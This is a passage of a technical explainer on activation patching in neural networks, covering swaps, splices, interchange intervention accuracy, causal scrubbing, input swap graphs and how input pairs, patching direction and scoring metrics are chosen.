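# Swapping and splicing activations inside a neural network to test whether its internal representations are interchangeable

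## What it means for an internal representation to be interchangeable

Activation patching is a family of experiments on a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies some of the activations, writes them into another computation and looks at the output. Suppose a language model is processing a sentence about the Colosseum, and replacing its activation for "Colosseum" with the one it forms for "Eiffel Tower" changes its answer from Rome to Paris. The two landmarks' representations are then interchangeable at that point in the network, because one can take the place of the other.

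The wider question is whether a network builds its answers out of reusable parts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John" because the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, and each part contributes roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that this was a claim about representations, while most machine-learning benchmarks test only behaviour. Exchanging pieces of a network's internal state tests the representations themselves, whereas a network can pass a behavioural benchmark by memorising or by using a trick that happens to fit the task.

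### Inside a transformer

Most of this work uses transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises this vector in sequence, each layer reading from it and adding to it. The running vector at one token position is called the residual stream.

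A layer has two working parts. The attention block, made up of several heads that work in parallel, brings in information from other token positions; in GPT-style models it has access only to the current position and earlier ones. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. With *i* for the token position and *l* for the layer, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as a sum:

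$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities for the next token.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, its vectors have the same number of dimensions at every layer. An experimenter can therefore take a vector out at layer 20 and insert it at layer 5, then test whether layer 6 can do anything useful with it. Overwriting a vector affects only the layers above it, at its own position and at positions to its right.

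Recording and overwriting activations takes little code. A hook, a small function attached to the network, runs when the computation reaches a chosen site (a layer, a token position and a component) and either saves the activation or replaces it, without changing the weights. The swap can cover the whole vector, one attention head's output, a single neuron (one number in a vector), or a direction that combines many neurons. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, note that anyone with the weights can rerun the same sentence under as many interventions as they like, whereas in medicine nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient on a different drug.

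### One swap in three runs

The textbook case has "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the donor input and "The Colosseum is in" as the base input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and Lincroft and colleagues both use it.

1. Run the donor input. The model predicts "Paris". Save the activation at the chosen site, say the residual stream at layer 20 over the last token of the landmark's name.
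2. Run the base input and note the ordinary answer, "Rome".
3. Run the base input again. When the computation reaches the matching site, replace the activation there with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

Papers often call the donor input the "source" or, in some designs, the "clean prompt". They call the base input the "target", the "destination" or the "corrupted prompt".

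If the third run ends in "Paris", the network has given the counterfactual answer, which is the output the hypothesis predicts after the exchange. The saved vector was then enough, in that sentence, to carry the difference between the two landmarks. When Lincroft and colleagues patched in the layer-20 vector at "Tower", the network's answer to a base prompt asking for the Colosseum's city switched from Rome to Paris. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the output typically lands somewhere between those of the two unpatched runs, so an experimenter has to measure how far it moved.

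If the answer stays "Rome", the landmark's identity may be stored at a different site, or the swap may have been made at too late a layer. Meng and colleagues propose that attention in the upper layers copies facts about the subject from the subject's position to the end of the prompt. After that, overwriting the subject's position can't change much.

Some swaps succeed for trivial reasons. The next-token prediction depends only on the top-layer vector at the final position, so replacing that vector forces the answer "Paris" regardless of how the network works internally. At the bottom layer, replacing all the landmark's token vectors has the same effect as changing the landmark in the prompt. The informative sites lie between these extremes, and researchers usually repeat the third run at many layers and positions to find them.

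### Four claims that an exchange can test

"Interchangeable" can mean several things, and a successful swap may support one of them while leaving the others open.

The weakest claim is that two inputs have the same content at a site. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from Redwood Research for testing hypotheses about how a network works, illustrates this with a toy network that takes in a few numbers. The hypothesis is that one component checks whether the first number is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass that check, so if the hypothesis is right, replacing the component's activation on one input with its activation on the other should not change the output. The Eiffel Tower swap, by contrast, was predicted to change the output in a specific way. A convincing test needs both kinds of prediction, because a swap at a site the network ignores also leaves the output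 unchanged.

Abstraction is the stronger claim that a representation keeps its meaning in other contexts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" are nearly the same sentence, so a swap between them can't show whether the landmark's vector would work in a question about the landmark's height. Testing that requires inserting the vector into a quite different context. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, suggest taking a country's vector from an ordinary sentence and inserting it in place of X in "The capital of X is". They acknowledge that the layers above the insertion still run and can add information of their own. A correct capital therefore shows that the vector identified the country in a form those layers could use, but not that the vector already contained the capital.

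Compositionality is the claim that one part of a representation can change while the rest stays the same. Swapping a whole vector can't establish this, because it replaces every part at once. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the activations for a prompt about the Colosseum also reflect that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location. The network could output "Paris" after a swap even if the vector didn't represent these features separately. Testing for separate parts means exchanging only a portion of the vector, such as one direction or subspace, then checking that the landmark changed and that the network still answers with a city if the base prompt asked for a city and the donor prompt asked for a country.

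The remaining claim is that two layers use the same format, meaning that one can correctly process vectors produced by the other. Equal vector length doesn't show whether they do. A common informal check is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix, normally used only on the last layer's output, to a vector from an intermediate layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that such readings are much less accurate in early layers. This could mean that early layers use a different format or that they haven't yet computed the answer, and the lower accuracy alone doesn't show which.

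### Why decoding a content does not show that the network uses it

Before interventions became common, researchers usually tested what a representation contained by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a property such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. High accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the property. But the probe learns its own weights and can use any pattern that improves its predictions, including patterns that the network's later layers ignore.

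A property can be decodable from a model's representations even if the model doesn't use it. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which a property was decodable even when it occurred in the data as random noise. They also cite a transformer that solved a task built from recombined hidden variables. Those variables could be decoded from its activations, but on unfamiliar tasks it didn't use them and failed.

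Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, ran probes and swaps on the same network, which makes it easy to see how the two methods' results differ. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. "Dance" entails "move", but negation reverses the relation, so "not move" entails "not dance". A two-step algorithm can solve the task by working out the relation between the two words, then reversing it if the sentence contains "not". The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a transformer language model, on the task and examined 36 sites inside it. Probes recovered the word relation with high accuracy at 34 of them.

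That would put the relation almost everywhere, if taken at face value. Geiger and colleagues then picked the most promising site and swapped vectors there between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps. If the vector served as the algorithm's intermediate variable, swapping in a vector from an example with the same word relation should not change the answer, and swapping in one from an example with the opposite relation should reverse it. They searched for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest group had 98 examples, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37.

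Groups that large would almost never arise by chance. The team estimated that the expected number with more than 20 members was below one in a hundred million. But 98 examples is under 4% of the data. That figure is probably a lower bound, because the team tested only one site exhaustively and its search method could have missed larger groups. The swaps show that the network follows the algorithm on some coherent families of examples, which is a much narrower claim than the probes seemed to support.

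A swap avoids the probe's main weakness because the network's own layers read the representation. But it can put the network in an off-distribution state, an internal state that no ordinary input would produce, and the network's behavior in that state may reveal little about its normal operation.

### Where the replacement comes from

Most exchange experiments fit one template, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues write as an assignment:

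$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*} \leftarrow f\big(h_i^{\,\ell}\big)$$

The right side is the activation at layer ℓ and position *i* of the donor run. It overwrites the site on the left side, in a run that may use a different prompt or even a different network. The optional function *f* transforms the activation; for a plain copy, it leaves the activation unchanged. Varying these terms gives most of the swapping and splicing methods.

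| Where the replacement comes from | Name | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same site, on another input | Swap | The two activations play the same role at that site |
| Another layer or position | Splice | The content is usable away from where it arose |
| Another network | Stitch | The two networks represent the input in compatible ways |
| Another layer's weights | Layer exchange | The layers can work on each other's inputs |

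The logit lens counts as a splice because it moves an intermediate vector straight to the top layer. Lenc and Vedaldi stitched non-transformer networks in 2015, before the work on language models. Stitching usually needs a small trained adapter as *f*.

Layer exchange doesn't fit the template, because the experimenter moves the computation rather than the activations, which change only as a result. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Zhao and others that transformer layers can be exchanged with minimal change in behaviour, and conjecture that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a given fact equally well.

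A replacement can also be an activation that doesn't come from any particular run. Zero ablation overwrites an activation with zeros, and mean ablation uses its average over many inputs. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, object to zeros because zero has no inherent meaning for an activation and may be a value the network never encounters. Ablations can show that a site matters, but not whether its content is interchangeable with other content.

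### The names and what they hide

The oldest name for this kind of swap is causal mediation analysis, which comes from statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the two effects. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. In their example, after reading "The nurse said that", a model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. To measure how much of this shift went through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and swapped in the value that neuron takes for "man".

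Geiger and colleagues called the same operation an "interchange intervention" in the same year. Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a site, while Geiger and colleagues compared each result with the output of a specific algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the counterfactual answer, later became the standard score for their approach.

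In its original form, causal tracing restores activations from the same sentence instead of swapping in activations from another. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject's token vectors, which usually spoiled the answer, and then restored the clean activation at a single site to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 over the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. This is good evidence about where the subject's information matters, but each test involves only one subject, so it can't show that one subject's representation can replace another's. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same three runs (clean, noised and restored) to a newer type of model,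 still under the name causal tracing.

Resample ablation, the building block of Redwood Research's method, swaps in a component's activation from another, randomly chosen input. Researchers usually use it to show that the component carries nothing relevant to the task, in which case the behaviour should persist after the swap.

Zhang and Nanda treat most of these names as synonyms. So do Heimersheim and Nanda, although they advise against "causal tracing", which some researchers use for the noise experiment and others for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose using "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors and "interchange intervention" for setting variables to the values they take on other inputs. Usage hasn't settled, so a reader comparing two papers still has to look up what each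 experimenter inserted and which run it came from.

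## Stating the hypothesis and predicting the result of a swap

Almost any interference with a network's internal state can change its output. Random noise or a vector from an unrelated input will often do so at a busy site. A changed output therefore shows only that later layers depend on the site in some way. The evidence is much stronger if the experimenter predicts which answer the swap should produce and the network then gives it.

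Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with an imaginary network that adds three digits. Call the digits *a*, *b* and *c*. A natural guess is that the network adds *a* and *b*, stores the sum at some site and adds *c* later. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input, for which the answer is 6, and (4, 5, 6) as the donor, for which it is 15. The result of a swap depends on what the site holds:

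- If it holds *a* + *b*, the swap replaces 3 with 9. The network still has the base input's *c*, so it should answer 9 + 3 = 12.
- If it holds only *a*, the answer should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.
- If the network doesn't use the site, the answer stays 6.
- If the site carries everything the answer depends on, the answer becomes 15.

If the swap had simply disrupted the network, the output could be any total from 0 to 27, so 12 is hard to attribute to chance. But that result only counts against hypotheses that predict a different total. Each donor digit is 3 larger than the base digit in the same place, so a site holding *a* + *c* or *b* + *c* would also give 12, while a site holding any single digit would give 9. The donor (4, 9, 2) is a better choice because it gives a different total for each hypothesis. With the same base, a site holding *a* + *b* would give 16, *a* + *c* would give 8, and *b*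 + *c* would give 12, while *a*, *b* and *c* alone would give 9, 13 and 5.

Some donors can't support the hypothesis. The first two digits of (2, 1, 9) add up to 3, just like those of the base input. If the site holds *a* + *b*, the swap replaces 3 with 3 and the answer should stay 6. The answer would also stay 6 if the network ignored the site, so that result is no evidence that the network stores the sum there. An output of 7 would still count against *a* + *b*, and would fit a site that holds only *a*. Geiger and colleagues call a pair of inputs "impactful" if the predicted answer differs from the base answer.

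### The algorithm, the alignment and the swap

To make such predictions systematically, an experimenter writes the hypothesis as a high-level causal model, which is a small algorithm with a rule for computing each variable from others. In the adder, *S* = *a* + *b* and *w* = *c* are intermediate variables, and the output is *S* + *w*. The network is also a causal model, with neurons as its variables, but it is far too large to read.

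An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm to a site in the network. The task fixes the sites of the input and output variables, so the experimenter only has to find sites for the intermediate ones. Many neurons may not be assigned to any variable. An alignment can also assign a variable to a learned direction or subspace, although more flexible alignments make a match easier to find.

The experimenter doesn't need to know how the network encodes the number 9. In their 2025 theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues define this part of the alignment through the inputs. The site's activation when the input is (4, 5, 6) counts as the network's version of *S* = 9. If two inputs with different values of *S* produce the same activation at the site, the definition fails, the site doesn't hold *S*, and the alignment is wrong.

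An interchange intervention then makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it for any causal model. With *M* for the model, *x* for the base input, *x′* for the donor and *V* for the variable or site:

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, x, x', V) = \text{output of } M \text{ on } x \text{ with } V \text{ fixed at its value on } x'$$

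Write *H* for the algorithm, *N* for the network and Π(*V*) for the site aligned with *V*. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, with respect to that variable, if the two outputs agree for every base and donor:

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(H, x, x', V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(N, x, x', \Pi(V))\big)$$

The function κ turns the network's raw output into an answer, for instance by picking the option with the highest probability.

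When there are several intermediate variables, one run can take their values from different donors. In the adder, an experimenter could take *S* from (4, 5, 6) and *w* from (2, 1, 9) in the same run. The answer should be 9 + 9 = 18, whatever the base input was. Such runs test whether the network can still combine the values correctly when each comes from a different input.

### Scoring a set of swaps

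Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often they do. For a set *D* of base and donor pairs, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{IntInv}(H,x,x',V)=\kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(N,x,x',\Pi(V))\big)\Big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. The 2022 definition uses every ordered pair of inputs. The adder has 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs, and for most real tasks experimenters have to sample. *D* can also be a dataset of pairs built for the purpose, as in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which tests whether the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. What counts as agreement depends on the task, as *PLOT* (2026), a method for finding alignments, makes explicit in its own definition.

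Suppose six swaps in a trained adder gave these invented results:

| Base | Donor | Prediction if the site holds *a* + *b* | Prediction if it holds only *a* | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| (2, 1, 9) | (4, 5, 6) | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 9, 2) | 16 | 9 | 14 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 9) | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (8, 1, 0) | 15 | 19 | 15 |

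The network gave the answer predicted for *a* + *b* in five of the six swaps, an accuracy of 83%. The hypothesis that the site holds only *a* scores zero. However, the last two rows can't support *a* + *b*, because their predicted answers are the same as the base answers. A site that the network ignored completely would match both rows and score 33%. Without those rows, *a* + *b* scores three out of four, or 75%.

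The result should be compared with that last number. In the adder, that number would normally be small, since only about 7% of random pairs have the same *a* + *b*. It would be larger for tasks with two or three possible answers, because many swaps there should leave the answer unchanged.

If the base and donor are the same input, the swap changes nothing. As Geiger and colleagues point out, interchange intervention accuracy then equals ordinary accuracy, the share of inputs the network gets right. Swaps between different inputs extend the test to combinations of internal values that may never occur together in normal use.

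### A network that is right on every input and fails under swaps

A tiny example from *Inducing Causal Structure* shows how far the two kinds of accuracy can come apart. The network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. It has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 when only one is, so the network is right on all four possible input combinations.

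The hypothesis is that *h*₁ represents the first input and *h*₂ the second. If (false, true) is the base and (true, false) is the donor, swapping *h*₁ gives the algorithm "true" from the donor and "true" from the base, so it answers "true". But the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and answers "false" because the sum is below 1. In an ordinary run with both inputs true, each hidden unit also receives 0.05 from the other input, which brings the sum above 1. Those contributions are missing after the swap because each unit's value comes from a run where the other input was false.

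Sixteen ordered pairs of inputs and two hidden units make 32 possible swaps. Six of them fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. That is only 6.25 percentage points above the 75% (24/32) that two units with no influence on the output would score. Only eight swaps should change the answer, and the network gets four of those right.

The failing states are artificial, since no ordinary input produces *h*₁ = 0.45 together with *h*₂ = 0.5. This is a fair reason not to draw conclusions from them about everyday behaviour. It is a weaker reason to keep the hypothesis, which treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as separate parts and so implies that any value of one should work with any value of the other.

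Geiger and colleagues use the example to introduce interchange intervention training, which trains a network on swaps with the algorithm's answers as labels. A single update on one failed swap raised the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and changed the output weights slightly. The network then scored 100% under swaps and still gave the right answer on all four ordinary inputs.

### Swaps in a language task

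In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks trained for natural language inference, the task of labeling the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A known algorithm generated the labels in this dataset. It compares the two sentences word by word, then combines the results step by step up a tree, first into relations between phrases and finally into the relation between the whole sentences.

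The training set in the version they used has just enough information for a simple symbolic model to solve the test set, so memorising examples doesn't help much. A fine-tuned BERT got 88.50% of the test examples right. A bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network, scored 99.42% on the training set but only 46.32% on the test set. Did BERT succeed because it had learned something like the tree?

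The team tested each phrase-level step as a separate hypothesis. Suppose the objects in the two base sentences are "some old book" and "some book". The phrase "old book" entails "book", which helps make the first sentence entail the second. If a site holds the relation between those phrases, swapping in its activation from another sentence pair with the opposite relation should change the label to neutral, while the network keeps using the base sentences for everything else.

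Testing every possible alignment would have taken too long, so for each step the team searched only the vectors above the words of the relevant phrases and, in BERT, those above two marker tokens added to its input. They took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and tested swaps for all million ordered pairs at each candidate site. As in their 2020 study of word relations, they then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap worked, so the result is a group size rather than an interchange intervention accuracy.

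The fine-tuned BERT had a substantial group of this kind for almost every step in the tree, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. The best site for the relation between the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, above the position for the first sentence's object adjective. Probes had found the same relation at nearly all the sites tested, but swaps worked at only a few.

This is decent evidence that BERT partly follows the tree, but the group sizes make its result look somewhat stronger than it is. A group needed only one swap with a predicted change of label, so most of its swaps could be ones predicted to leave the label unchanged. The team also searched many sites and reported the best one. They ran a search for the LSTM too, and it still did badly, so searching alone is unlikely to explain BERT's result.

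A failed search is also hard to interpret. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss real structure.

Looking for groups shows which inputs the hypothesis fits, unlike a single percentage. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) returns to this approach. It calls two inputs interchange-consistent if swaps between them give the predicted result for every variable in the algorithm. Inputs outside the consistent groups indicate where the hypothesis needs improvement.

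### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions compare the network's output after each swap with the output an algorithm gives for the same swap. Causal scrubbing, the Redwood Research method, makes only swaps that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is true, but it makes as many at once as the hypothesis permits. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, places the two methods in the same family.

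In Redwood's toy network, component A supposedly checks whether the first number is greater than 3, and B does the same for the second number. Component D supposedly combines them and reports whether either check passed, and C supposedly doesn't matter. To scrub the network on the input (5, 6, 7), the method starts at the output and works backwards:

1. For D, pick a random input on which at least one check passes, as on (5, 6, 7).
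2. For A, pick another random input that agrees with D's new input on the first check. Do the same for B and the second check, with a separately chosen input.
3. For C, use an activation from any input at all.
4. Inside A, keep only a first number that passes or fails as required, and take everything else from random inputs. Treat B likewise.

The network computes its final output from activations taken from many inputs that share only what the hypothesis treats as relevant. If the hypothesis is right, the network's average loss (its error measure) should stay about the same.

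Redwood tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The team thought that two attention heads checked whether the string began with an open parenthesis and had equal numbers of both kinds, while another head checked the nesting depth. They measured performance on a scale where 100% is the loss of the intact network and 0% is its loss with randomly shuffled labels. The score was 88% when they added a detailed account of how the first two heads worked, 84% when they added one for the nesting head instead, and 72% when they added both. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, with up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so the test exposes more errors.

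Even 72% overstates the result. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, but giving every string the same probability of being balanced would have produced a loss of about 0.57. The 72% is measured against a baseline with shuffled labels, which is easy to beat because shuffling the labels gives a very confident network a very high loss.

The other test concerned induction, in which a network continues a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text reaches "A" again, the network predicts "B". The usual simple account of how a two-layer network does this recovered only 35% of the performance. The team then let the network compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and allowed information to flow along some extra paths, which raised the figure to 86%. The method was clearly useful for showing that the simple account was incomplete. But one of the researchers wrote a few months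 later that they no longer knew what such percentages meant, or how complete an explanation has to be before it is any good.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on artificial networks whose workings were known, and reports that it did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. Of 24 hypotheses about the order, the correct one had an error of 0, and hypotheses that got more of the additions wrong had larger errors. Hypotheses that only switched the two digits in the first addition scored as well as the correct one, as they should.

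The same tests also revealed false hypotheses that pass. One program added up a list of numbers but always gave a total 2 too high. The last number was always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis was that the program ignored it. Swapping in a random last number left the error at 2 half the time, removed it in a quarter of cases, and raised it to 4 in another quarter. The average error was still 2, so the false hypothesis got a perfect score. Looking at individual examples would have exposed the mistake, so the write-up advises against relying on averages, especially for networks that do badly at the task.

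Vague hypotheses can also pass causal scrubbing too easily. If a hypothesis treats every detail of the input as relevant, it permits no swaps and passes automatically. And if two features always occur together in the data, the method can't show which one the network uses.

### Input swap graphs

An experimenter who has no good guess about what a site holds can run the swaps first and form a hypothesis afterwards, using input swap graphs, a technique from the AI safety company Conjecture. The experimenter picks one component and perhaps a hundred inputs. For every ordered pair of inputs, the experimenter runs the network on one, replaces the component's activation with its activation on the other, and records how much the output changes. In the resulting graph, each input is a point, and links join inputs whose activations can replace each other with little effect on the output. If the points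 form clusters, the next step is to work out what the inputs in each cluster have in common.

In a toy program with two inputs *a* and *b*, each cluster for one component contained inputs with the same last digit of *b*. This suggested that the component stored that digit, a correct guess made without reading the program.

The main test used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". Earlier work had found that attention head 9.9 copies the correct name to the output. The head's swap graph split into clear clusters by the correct name, apart from some odd cases in sentences about a bone. The researcher had limited the dataset to five names so that each cluster would be large enough to see.

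A more interesting result was one nobody had been looking for. In another model with the same architecture, a head's inputs split into two clusters that fitted none of the expected variables but matched the gender of the repeated name (Bob, in the example). Head 9.7 in GPT-2 small behaves the same way. The original study of this task identified it as a weak backup for heads like 9.9 but did not identify its link to gender. A researcher testing only hypotheses written in advance would probably have missed the link too, because the task doesn't require gender.

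But clusters can mislead. Suppose a program adds *a* and *b* and outputs only whether the sum is odd or even. Inputs with sums of 4 and 10 will look interchangeable at a site that stores the full sum, because the last step discards the difference. Links can also run in only one direction. If a program multiplies *a* by *b* and *a* is 0, any value can replace *b* without effect, but the reverse swap may well change the answer. Conjecture advises measuring the network's full output distribution and using datasets in which the candidate variables take few values.

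The method worked less well in larger models, where most graphs didn't separate cleanly. As a check, the researcher used the clusters to choose swaps that should make the models output a different name. The new name became more likely as the researcher swapped more heads, but even with over 10% of all heads replaced, its probability stayed far below what the large models had given the original name.

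## Choosing the inputs, the direction and the score

Two researchers can test the same hypothesis on the same network and get different results because they chose different pairs of inputs, copied activations in opposite directions or scored the output differently. These choices also determine what a successful swap is evidence for.

### Building pairs of inputs

A swap can only reveal something that differs between the base and the donor. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swaps between these prompts will find sites that distinguish the two politicians, but not sites that make the answer a country, because those sites do the same thing in both runs.

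An experimenter therefore picks the property of interest and changes only that. For "The Colosseum is in", an Italian version of the sentence helps locate where the model represents the language, while "The Louvre is in" helps locate the landmark. In the name-completion task, a different word or two in the donor changes what the swap can find. Take "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" as the base, with the answer "Alice":

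| Donor | Its answer | What differs from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Carol and Bob … Bob gave a drink to | Carol | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Alice gave a drink to | Bob | Both the answer's name and its position |
| Alice and Bob … Carol gave a drink to | Unclear | Whether any name is repeated |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like these for exploring a network. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend using a wide range of prompts that together vary everything it mentions.

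The two prompts also need matching token positions, because a swap copies a vector to the same position in the other run. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) generates its prompts separately for each model's tokenizer so that every substituted name remains a single token. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) discards pairs with different token counts. This requirement can rule out some experiments. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models cope with deleted words, replaced words, scrambled spelling and distracting sentences. In pretrained language models, they could patch only the inputs with replaced words or scrambled spelling, because deleting words or adding sentences breaks the alignment.

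Even a well-aligned pair can leave two explanations open. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. Suppose the base number is above 5 and the donor number isn't. A swap that changes "dog" to "cat" could have transferred either the fact that the condition is false or the word "cat" itself. They separated these possibilities by adding donors with the rule reversed:

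| Donor | Prediction if the site holds the condition | Prediction if it holds the answer word |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number not above 5 | cat | cat |
| Reversed rule, number above 5 | dog | cat |
| Reversed rule, number not above 5 | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, swaps at the last token in layers 20 to 22 followed the condition. The second donor in the table never changed the answer there, while the third changed it at least 97% of the time. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, and the second donor changed the answer 99% of the time and the third 0%. Testing only the first donor would not have revealed this boundary.

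Some experimenters corrupt the input with noise, as in causal tracing, instead of building an aligned second prompt. Noise doesn't supply a counterfactual answer, and the result can depend on how much the experimenter adds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tried nine noise levels in GPT-2 small and found that the set of apparently important components changed with the level. Results aren't always this sensitive to the corruption. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering the input to ESM-3, a protein language model, and found that the choice affected how many components the search picked out more than the underlying mechanism.

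### Restoring and damaging

Suppose a model answers correctly on one input and incorrectly on a corrupted version of it. Copying an activation from the correct run into the corrupted one, often called "denoising", tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the opposite direction, often called "noising", tests whether the original activation was necessary for the right answer.

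The two directions can find different components. Imagine that *A* and *B* both feed into *C*, which determines the answer. In the good run *A* and *B* are both 1, and in the corrupted run both are 0. The table gives the value of *C*:

| Circuit | Good run | Corrupted run | Restore only *A* | Damage only *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = *A* AND *B* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *C* = *A* OR *B* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

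In the AND circuit, restoring *A* has no effect because *B* is still wrong, but damaging *A* makes the answer wrong. In the OR circuit, restoring *A* is enough to recover the answer, but damaging it has no effect because *B* is enough on its own. A researcher who only damages good runs can therefore overlook a component that has a backup.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case in which *A* and *B* contribute separate amounts to a sum, so both directions detect them. They propose running both searches and comparing the results. Connections found only by damaging belong to AND circuits, those found only by restoring belong to OR circuits, and those found by both belong to sums. This works only if the two searches are about equally sensitive; otherwise, some sums will look like AND or OR circuits. In their experiments, OR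 circuits typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND circuits often joined routes for different functions that the task needed.

Restoring activations can also identify a late site but miss the earlier ones it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, damaging activations identifies the head, the neuron and both words, while restoring them identifies only the neuron, whose activation already reflects the earlier steps.

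If both prompts are ordinary sentences with their own answers, neither is corrupted. Inserting the Eiffel Tower's vector into the Colosseum run both restores "Paris" and damages "Rome". It still makes sense to run the swap both ways. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used 160 prompt pairs to change Qwen3-4B's preference from short-term to long-term and vice versa, and analysed the two directions separately because the model might not represent the options symmetrically.

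### Measuring how far the output moved

The simplest way to score a set of swaps is to count flips, the cases where the answer changes. Flip counts miss partial effects, so most exploratory work also uses the model's raw token scores, called logits. The logit difference (LD) is the donor answer's logit minus the base answer's, which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities.

Thavarasa and Sukumar turn this into a recovery score:

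$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

If the logit difference is −2 in the base run, +3 in the donor run and +1.5 after the swap, then

$$R = \frac{1.5-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = \frac{3.5}{5} = 0.7$$

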